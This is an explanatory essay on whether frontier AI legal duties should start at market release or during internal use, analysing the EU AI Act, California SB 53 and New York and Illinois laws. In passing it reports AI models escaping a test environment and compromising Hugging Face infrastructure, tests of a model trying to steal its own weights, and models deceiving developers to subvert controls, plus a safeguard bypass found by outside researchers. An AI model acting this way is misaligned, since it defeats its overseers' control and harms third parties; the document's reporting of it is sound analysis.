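# Arguments for keeping AI regulatory duties tied to market release

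## What it means to start legal duties at release

AI regulation places duties on the companies that build AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing information about it or reporting accidents. Lawmakers must also choose when each duty begins. They have mostly chosen release, when a company makes its model available to outsiders, for payment or free. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this choice to product law, where duties begin when goods enter the market. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 tie much of what they require to release, both with exceptions.

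The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because their developers use them for real work inside the company before anyone else can use them. This is called internal use or internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and a company may keep a model in-house permanently. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

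### The life of one frontier model

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic built and began using in early 2026, is a good example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes much of what happened before any customer used it.

A developer first plans a training run by deciding how much computing power, data and money to put into it. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the developer can estimate the total computation before the run starts, so a regulator could in principle learn of a model before it exists.

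Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of data, mostly by predicting text. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as intended. Anthropic saved versions of the model along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints, and a late checkpoint can already do useful work. There was also a "helpful only" version without safeguards. At this stage "the model" is a set of related files, and a statute has to specify which of them a duty covers.

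Safety testing ran alongside training. Anthropic had let employees use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. Mythos Preview looked strong enough that the company first limited access to a small group for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For instance, they replayed a week of real internal coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the restriction.

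Internal use began on February 24, 2026, while Anthropic was still training the model. Employees used early versions in their work, and Anthropic adjusted the training several times after seeing the model misbehave there. Internal use was therefore partly real use of the model and partly further testing.

The limited preview followed on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and decided against general availability because of the model's hacking ability. Partner access of this kind is release in the sense defined above, even though the public cannot buy the model. Some outside pilot users and outside testers, including government bodies, had also used the model. This makes the boundary of release even less clear, because a drafter has to decide whether a tester counts as an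 outsider.

Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public on June 9, when it offered a successor in two forms that shared one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 was available to selected partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

What customers could get from Fable 5 also changed within a month of launch. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for all users. Anthropic then added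 a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on July 1.

Lawmakers could attach a duty at any of these points.

| Event in the model's life | A duty that could begin there |
|---|---|
| The developer plans a very large training run | Notify the government |
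| Training starts | Protect the weights against theft |
| A checkpoint shows a dangerous ability in testing | Report the result and add safeguards |
| Employees start using the model for real work | Assess the risks of internal use and monitor it |
| Selected outsiders get access | Publish a safety report |
| The public gets access | Submit to outside testing, or obtain approval first |
| The developer changes the model or its safeguards | Repeat the assessment |

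### Triggers, and three questions that get confused

A trigger is the event that makes a legal duty apply. With a release trigger, duties begin only when the developer releases the model. If all the duties in the table had a release trigger, none of them would apply during the first four events.

Arguments about triggers go wrong when people confuse three questions: whom the law covers, when the duty begins, and what the developer must then do. Suppose a law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and requires it to send the regulator a confidential risk summary when employees start using a new model. A critic who finds this too burdensome might object to the spending threshold, the timing or the summary. Moving the trigger to release addresses only the objection to timing. The company still has to write the summary, which takes about as much work as before.

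In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take some care to separate whom a law covers from what it requires, and they use the $1 billion line as an illustration. They use the word "trigger" for whatever brings a company or model under a law, which is mainly the "whom" question. Much of the policy literature does the same, and readers have to check which meaning each author intends.

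Legislators have often used a computing threshold to decide whom the law covers. The threshold is counted in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and doesn't measure speed. (Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly describe a threshold as operations per second.) Heim and Koessler calculate that a common processor, the Nvidia A100, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at 312 trillion operations per second. A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore corresponds to roughly 530,000 processor-weeks, or 53,000 such chips running at full speed for ten weeks. Few developers can afford that much computing, and none would use it by accident.

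Heim and Koessler defend training computation thresholds as a first filter because training computation correlates with a model's abilities, is easy to calculate, and can be checked by outsiders such as the companies that rent out the computers. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and they would not use it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. The computation behind the largest training runs has also been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold set at the level of the most advanced models soon covers models well behind the newest ones.

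Ball and Ramakrishnan are harsher, pointing to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that did better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models, though it almost certainly fell below the usual 10²⁶ threshold. Part of its strength came from computation it used while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

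A FLOP threshold can determine which companies a law covers, but it does not determine when their duties begin, although people often talk as if it did. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required companies to tell the government about training runs that were under way or planned. A legislature could use the same threshold, cover the same companies, and require nothing until release.

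The duties a law could place on a developer range from light to heavy. The developer may have to disclose information, publicly or in confidence. For models used internally, Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The developer may also have to assess risks and act on the findings, or get permission before going further, as a drug company does before selling a medicine. Or it may have to pay for harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined several of these duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If they failed to do so, the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages.

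The three answers are more independent of one another than the public debate suggests. For example, a law could require only a one-page notice at the start of training, or it could impose very heavy duties that begin much later.

### Duties in advance and liability after harm

Developers must comply with duties of disclosure, assessment and permission in advance, whether or not anything goes wrong, while liability for harm begins with an injury. The injured party sues, and under negligence law a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care.

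Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard economic comparison of the two approaches, and it names four factors that decide which works better. Liability has the advantage when a company understands its own risks better than any official does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. It also tends to have lower administrative costs, since courts act only after harm occurs. Advance rules have the advantage when a company could never pay for all the harm it might cause, or expects to escape a lawsuit, because it then has too little reason to be careful. On this basis Shavell judged it broadly rational that societies leave ordinary accidents to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

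Frontier AI developers know far more than regulators, which favours liability after harm occurs, but the worst harms could exceed any company's assets, which favours regulation in advance. Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on each. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave liability an important but secondary role, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied that liability deals with the core problem directly and should be central. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) has since argued that advance regulation is urgently needed, because liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse when society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

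Liability does not need a regulatory trigger. If an unreleased model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could try to sue, and the fact that no customer had ever bought the model would not by itself defeat the claim. A release trigger therefore matters chiefly for duties that apply before any harm occurs. Its supporters can fairly say that some law usually still applies before release. How reassuring that is depends on whether the victim can find out what happened and whether the company can pay.

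### Use, development and release

A well-known dispute in American AI policy is whether to regulate the use of AI or its development. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for regulating use, on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no separate body of law dictates how to make hammers. Perault argues that legislators likewise chose not to regulate the internet's basic protocols and held people accountable for how they used them.

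A rule on use applies to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan examine, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to things such as jobs, loans and insurance. Businesses using AI would have had to do much of that work. A rule on development, such as the 2023 executive order, applies to developers while they are building an AI system.

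Like a rule on development, a release trigger can govern the model itself. It can require the developer to test for dangerous abilities, document the training and fix faults, whatever customers later do with the product. Unlike a rule on development, it applies only once outsiders can get the model. Car safety works roughly this way. The manufacturer has to meet crash standards before selling a car, and the driver is responsible for the driving.

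A company can also use a model without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful in-house model to make money on the financial markets. A rule on the use of AI in trading, whoever does it, could cover this, but a release trigger would not, because no outsider ever gets the model. People who defend regulation of use often speak as if they were also defending a release trigger. In a conversation that a16z published, Guido Appenzeller asks lawmakers to leave researchers alone and suggests that regulation usually makes most sense once a product "hits the market" and "you can talk about use". This combines two separate positions, since someone could consistently support strict rules on how companies use their own unreleased models and still oppose any rule on how they train them.

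### The arguments in brief

Supporters of a release trigger first argue that a release is easier to see than internal use. A release is public, and it produces evidence as customers complain, researchers run tests, and journalists and competitors look closely. Internal use may grow gradually, with what Kwon and Casper call "no single triggering moment", so regulators can observe and prove little about it.

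Supporters of release-based duties also want to protect research. Scientists learn by trying things that mostly fail, and a duty attached to each training run or experiment would slow research, including safety research. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal use, accept that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments.

Supporters also argue that the public encounters a model when it is released, and that the dangers of an unreleased model are largely speculative. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, therefore urges lawmakers to focus on harmful uses until they better understand the additional risks AI brings.

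Finally, supporters fear that regulating development would be overreach. According to the same episode, such rules are hard to define and quickly go out of date. Elsewhere, a16z argues that audits and assessments burden startups most. It also warns that American states may exceed their constitutional authority when they regulate how companies build models.

The argument against starting legal duties at release is that some dangers arise before a model has any customers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists theft of the model, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues unintended goals while its developers train it or work with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds the possibility of an intelligence explosion inside a company that has released nothing. An intelligence explosion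 is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research.

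## Finding when the duties in a law begin

Anyone who argues about a release trigger first has to know which laws have one. This is hard to find out because legislators rarely state in a single clause when a duty begins. A reader has to begin with the scope clause, which lists the companies and activities the law covers. The next step is to read the definitions, where a word like "deploy" may be narrower or wider than in ordinary speech, and then the exemptions. The reader can then go through the duties one at a time and look for the event that starts each of them.

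A law's definitions can mislead readers about when its duties begin. Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025 that defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. This definition seems to tie the duties to release. But another section obliges every company that develops advanced AI for interstate or foreign commerce to hand over code, training data and model weights whenever the government asks, even if the company has released nothing. The bill's ban covers only deployment that breaks the rules, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the government would have no way to enforce the duty against a company that kept its model in-house. It is therefore also useful to check what happens to a company that ignores a duty, because the penalty can start later than the duty does.

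### Whom and what the EU AI Act covers

The current text of the EU AI Act dates from July 27, 2026, when a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. The most consequential change, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, and the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so they remained in force.

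The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from an AI system, which is roughly a model together with the software that lets somebody use it. Article 2(1), the scope clause, covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, and "deployers" in the EU, meaning organisations or people who use an AI system. California's law uses "deploy" differently, to mean giving a model to outsiders.

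Under Article 3, "placing on the market" means supplying a system or model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".

For AI systems, the text comes close to explicitly covering internal use. If an American developer gives the staff of its Dublin office an in-house coding agent, it has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. Pistillo argues for this reading and points out that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal systems from external ones. The main uncertainty is how courts will interpret "in the Union".

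Pistillo extends the argument to output. If the developer runs the agent only in California, where it automates AI research, and then sends the results to researchers in the EU, the clause on output could also apply, though this argument is weaker. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) calls this part of the scope clause difficult and traces it at least partly to a worry that organisations would send EU data abroad for processing and take back only the results. A company that shares research findings between its own offices is doing something rather different.

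Being covered by the Act does not by itself create much work. Most duties on AI systems concern high-risk uses, which would not normally include using a coding agent. The duties that matter to a frontier developer apply to its models. Developers have to document general-purpose models, and if a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they also have to assess and reduce that risk. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. It uses "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, only for systems.

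### A general-purpose model that nobody sells

A developer that wanted to keep an unreleased model outside the Act would first point out that the Act has two triggers for systems but only one for models. A court could presume that the drafters intended this difference. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also ties the model duties to market release. On this reading, a company that never sells or gives away its model has no duties under the model rules.

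The best argument on the other side also comes from Recital 97. Employees can do little with raw model weights, so the developer connects the model to an interface, gives it tools and permissions, and lets it read the company's code. The result is an AI system, which the developer puts into service by giving it to staff in the EU. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The model duties then apply, even if no customer has access to the model. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than the alternatives, and Kwon and Casper think it would cover most models that developers use internally for real work. This reading would exclude little more than models that nobody has yet connected to anything.

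A more ambitious argument is that using a model internally already counts as placing it on the market. The definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's general guide to EU product law describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes goods for use in a trader's own business. A company that gives its staff a model to speed up their work might fit both descriptions. Pistillo sets out this argument but has doubts about it. It strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

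Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but never internal general-purpose models, it could apply to a modest specialised tool but not to a company's most capable models, which would be odd in a law concerned with systemic risk. This argument isn't decisive, because the duties on general-purpose models are in some ways a lighter version of the duties on systems, and legislators may have been content for the lighter duties to start later.

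The argument about integration has its own weakness because it depends on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the articles. Pistillo relies on this rule elsewhere to reject a recital that seems to widen the exemption for research. A developer could use the same rule to argue that Recital 97 adds a trigger for models that Article 2(1) doesn't contain. The likely answer is that the recital explains what "placing on the market" includes and doesn't contradict the articles. That seems the better view, but the developer would have a respectable case in court.

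Recital 97 also makes an exception for a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes. The model duties should "in any case" not apply if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons. A model that ranks job applicants fails the second condition. The in-house trading model from the previous section might well meet both, since it serves no customer and need not affect anyone's rights.

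The exception is hardest to apply to AI research. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for the next commercial model and runs the experiments behind it, the Commission could reasonably call that process essential for providing a product. The company could reply that its human researchers would have built the same product, only more slowly. The exception is most useful to a company that has stopped releasing anything, because it can say that there is no product for its research to be essential to. This is close to the situation that most worries critics of release triggers. But the exception also supports the view that internal use is generally covered, because the drafters would have had no reason to exempt part of it if internal use could never start the model duties.

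The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from this incident and argues that the EU AI Act may still cover models a company never releases. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but this doesn't settle whether the Act covers internal models, because a company may report out of caution. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not do so for future ones.

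Pistillo still calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. A cautious company would plan on being covered, at least if it has staff in the EU. Legislators elsewhere who want to cover internal use should not copy this wording.

### The two research exemptions

Article 2 contains two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts certain systems and models that are themselves research tools, even after the company has started using them.

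Article 2(8) exempts the early part of a model's life, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers everything from planning through pre-training to post-training or only some of those activities. Recital 25 is clearer about when the exemption ends. A company that puts a system into service as a result of its research has to comply from then on. If internal use counts as putting into service, the exemption ends when employees start using the model for real work.

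On the wide reading, the exemption for developing Claude Mythos Preview ended in February 2026, when Anthropic's employees began using the model, assuming some of them were in the EU. On the narrow reading, it lasted until the first European partner got access, in April at the earliest. Anthropic was still training the model while employees used it, so development that Article 2(8) would normally exempt overlapped with use that may have ended the exemption.

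Article 2(6) exempts only systems and models that a company builds specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". A model that also writes marketing copy or reviews contracts therefore does not qualify, and Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act. The recital also distinguishes product-oriented research from scientific research but defines neither.

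Pistillo bases the boundary on a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up a factory process. Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. A "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the fault, would probably pass both. A system that finds ways to use a company's processors more efficiently would fail, because it improves the company's products.

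Neither scale nor purpose is a reliable test of whether work is scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly science despite its size, and the EU's data protection law doesn't mention scale when it describes scientific research. Purpose is hard to determine because a learning method that comes out of pure research may end up in a product the next year. Still, a frontier developer that uses a general-purpose model to speed up work on its commercial models would have trouble qualifying for a research exemption. Academics may not be exempt either. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that where the Act covers their work, researchers inside or outside the EU face the same rules as Google or Anthropic.

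### The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models on July 18, 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that they aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. This supports the wide reading, though the guidelines have to be read with the exception in Recital 97 for processes that serve no third party. The Commission's view matters more than it did a year ago. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

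Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show how they will meet the model duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk that the Act already covers. Signatories assess these models' risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model is on the market. They also agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The risks they have to consider include a model's ability to automate AI research.

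This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for development in Article 2(8). The most likely reading is that a company that intends to release a model has to do the assessments during development, because it cannot do them afterwards. It remains unclear whether the Act covers the model of a company that never intends to release anything.

The Code's most detailed document is the Model Report, which contains evaluation results and describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. Signatories must provide this report when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper infer that, for purely internal models, regulators would mostly see reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level. But they also accept the argument that a model built into an internal system counts as placed on the market. If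 that argument is right, signatories would seem to have to provide a Model Report for internal models too, and regulators would see much more than Kwon and Casper expect.

### California's SB 53

The text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model, whether to use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. Giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. Sending a model to an outside evaluator for safety testing is therefore not deployment, but giving it to a partner for cybersecurity work is.

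The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

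Only one of the law's main duties is tied to release. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report is brief and covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card like those Anthropic publishes can serve as the report.

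Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not they have a release coming. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from developing and storing a model. The framework must describe how the company manages such risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and must cover the security of unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

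SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long employees use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company builds it into its operations or how far people rely on its output. Presumably, a few engineers trying a checkpoint for an afternoon would not count as extensive use and a whole company using it every day would, but each developer decides for itself about the cases in between.

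Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The reporting clause requires companies to report assessments but does not require them to carry any out. The obligation to assess comes from the framework, which the company writes and then has to follow, so what California receives depends a good deal on what the company has promised to do.

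This duty follows a three-month schedule, regardless of when internal use of a model begins. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before partners got access, so the first summary to mention such a model could easily arrive after its release. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, and at least one summary would have been due in that time.

Reportable incidents can also occur inside the company, not just in the market. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows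 materially greater catastrophic risk. This could happen before any release. Other parts of the definition are narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a theft by a foreign government that hurt no one might not have to be reported under that heading.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Kwon and Casper describe it as nearly identical to SB 53 in how it treats internal use. Developers do not have to produce a transparency report until they deploy a model, which means making it available to a third party. Their framework must cover internal use, and large developers must send confidential summaries every quarter. Like SB 53, the Act does not define "extensively". Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Act applies only to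 models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company but doesn't reveal which models it has. This duty begins earlier in a model's life than any in SB 53, and its timing resembles that of the notice of training runs that the 2023 executive order required.

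Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, so the audit isn't tied to any particular release. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the audit begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, while disclosure to the state and the whistleblower rules start in 2027.

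Illinois introduced little that was new in its definitions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as sharing their scope, definitions and core obligations. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the final bill required a transparency report before a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, and a framework that covers risks from internal use. An earlier version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, contained California's phrase about using a model "extensively internally" word for word.

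California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule for confidential summaries. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency must agree to any schedule other than every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The agency could therefore refuse to agree to a different schedule unless it included a summary whenever a company starts using a new model internally. That would come close to a trigger based on internal use without changing the statute. Illinois developers also have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

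The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and cites a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, as an example. Whether a company must have such a framework depends on its size and its models, and the obligation continues between releases.

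### What the laws have in common

Few of the frontier AI laws enacted so far apply only at release and leave internal use alone, although introductions to the subject usually describe AI laws that way and many earlier proposals fit that description. In each of the three states, the transparency report is the only major duty that begins at release. The EU comes closest to a release trigger, but only if the narrow reading of Article 2(1) is correct.

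Supporters of release triggers can still point to some details in their favor. Before release, the American laws mostly require paperwork that companies write themselves, and the public sees little of it beyond the framework. No state requires a company to get permission before it starts using a new model internally.

The revenue threshold also indirectly ties some duties to release. Suppose a well-funded company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, uses it only for research and has never sold anything. In California it is a frontier developer and must report critical incidents. But without $500 million in revenue, its own or its affiliates', it is not a large frontier developer, so it owes neither a framework nor summaries of internal risk. New York and Illinois also require internal-use summaries only from large developers. A company normally earns that much by releasing products, so the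 duties on internal use mainly apply to companies that have already released something. A threshold based on research spending, like the $1 billion one that Ball and Ramakrishnan give as an illustration, would not have this gap.

| Law | Duty | Starting event |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the model and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risk | Placing the model on the EU market; on the wide reading, also putting an internal system built on it into service in the EU |
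| EU Code of Practice | Assess risks throughout the model's life | None of its own: once the Act covers the model, the duty extends back into development |
| EU Code of Practice | Submit a detailed Model Report | Placing the model on the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Report serious incidents | An incident at any stage in the life of a covered model |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal use | Becoming a large frontier developer |
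| California SB 53 | Publish a transparency report | Making a new or substantially modified model available to a third party |
| California SB 53 | Send confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Discovery of the incident (15 days) |
| New York RAISE Act | File a disclosure statement | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state |
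| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework that covers internal use | Becoming a large frontier developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a transparency report | Making a new model available to a third party |
| New York RAISE Act | Send confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | The incident (72 hours) |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Publish a framework that covers internal use | Being a large frontier developer, from January 2028 |
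| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Hire an independent auditor every year | January 2028, or 90 days after becoming a large frontier developer |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Send confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
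| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Report critical safety incidents | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (72 hours) |

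## Checking whether a regulator can see and prove the event

The most practical argument for a release trigger is that people outside the company can see a release. A legal duty does little good if none of them can tell that it has begun. When a company releases a model, it announces the release, publishes prices and opens accounts, so the regulator finds out when everyone else does. The announcement is dated, and if the company later disputes the date, the regulator can check customers' invoices. An official can also open an account and try the model. The regulator also has a convenient penalty, which is to keep the model off the market until the company complies.

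A company holds nearly all the evidence of how it uses a model internally, most of it on its own computers. Suppose a law requires a risk assessment before employees start using a model, and a company files one on June 1. To show that the company was late, the regulator has to prove that engineers were already doing real work with the model in May. The company can answer that the engineers were only testing, or that the May model was a different model, since engineers keep replacing one checkpoint with the next. If the duty began at release, the regulator could use a dated copy of the company's price list to prove that the model was already on sale.

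An unenforceable duty can also do harm. Careful companies pay to comply while careless ones ignore it, so the regulator hears only from the careful ones and thinks the industry is more careful than it is.

The argument is limited, though, because a release shows a regulator only that the duty has begun. To check whether the company tested the model properly beforehand, the regulator needs the company's internal documents, whichever trigger the law uses.

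### Four tests for a trigger

A drafter can ask four questions about any triggering event. Can people outside the company see it? Does it have a clear date? Can the regulator prove it happened if the company denies it? Would the company lose much by avoiding it?

| Trigger | Visible from outside? | Clear date? | Provable? | Costly to avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes, by using the model | Yes, the company gives up sales |
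| Training passes a compute threshold | Partly, through chip purchases and rented computers | Yes, by calculation | From the company's records or its landlord's | Usually |
| Start of training | Hardly | Only if the law says which runs count | From the company's records | No, if the company can extend a small run later |
| First internal use | No | Yes, if the company logs access | From logs and employees' testimony | No, if the company can call the use "testing" |
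| "Extensive" internal use | No | No | Hardly, unless the law gives a number | No |

Governments can act quickly against a released model, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed. But those controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a government with the right powers can regulate what happens inside a company too.

A compute threshold has a clear date because a model crosses it when the operations used in training reach a set number. In the earlier example, 53,000 Nvidia A100s running at full speed took ten weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. The same chips would pass 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, after one week. Real chips run well below full speed, which pushes both dates back, but a regulator could still find them in the company's logs. If the company rents its computers, their owner can also confirm roughly how much computing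 it bought, but a developer with its own data centres has no outside supplier to confirm this. Avoiding the threshold usually means training a weaker model, although o1-mini was an exception.

The start of training is hard to define as a legal trigger because a large developer starts training runs all the time. Some are trials, some fail and restart, and some continue from a checkpoint of an older model. A drafter therefore has to specify a size, such as "any run that the company intends to take past 10²⁶ operations", but intention is hard to prove. A company could plan a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and decide in the last week to extend it past the threshold. The regulator would need budgets and chip reservations to show that the company had meant to do so all along.

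First internal use is easier to date than its critics suggest. Anthropic could say that employees began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24 because it controls who has access. Kwon and Casper's remark that internal use may have "no single triggering moment" applies more to how a company comes to rely on a model than to the day it first gives staff access.

Choosing which access counts is harder. If a developer lets a few engineers try a new checkpoint every week, a duty triggered by first access would begin about fifty times a year. A drafter could limit the trigger to the first use by employees outside the team that trains the model, or to the first time the model gets permission to change the company's code. Companies could still describe real use as extended testing, which would be far easier for them than going without the model.

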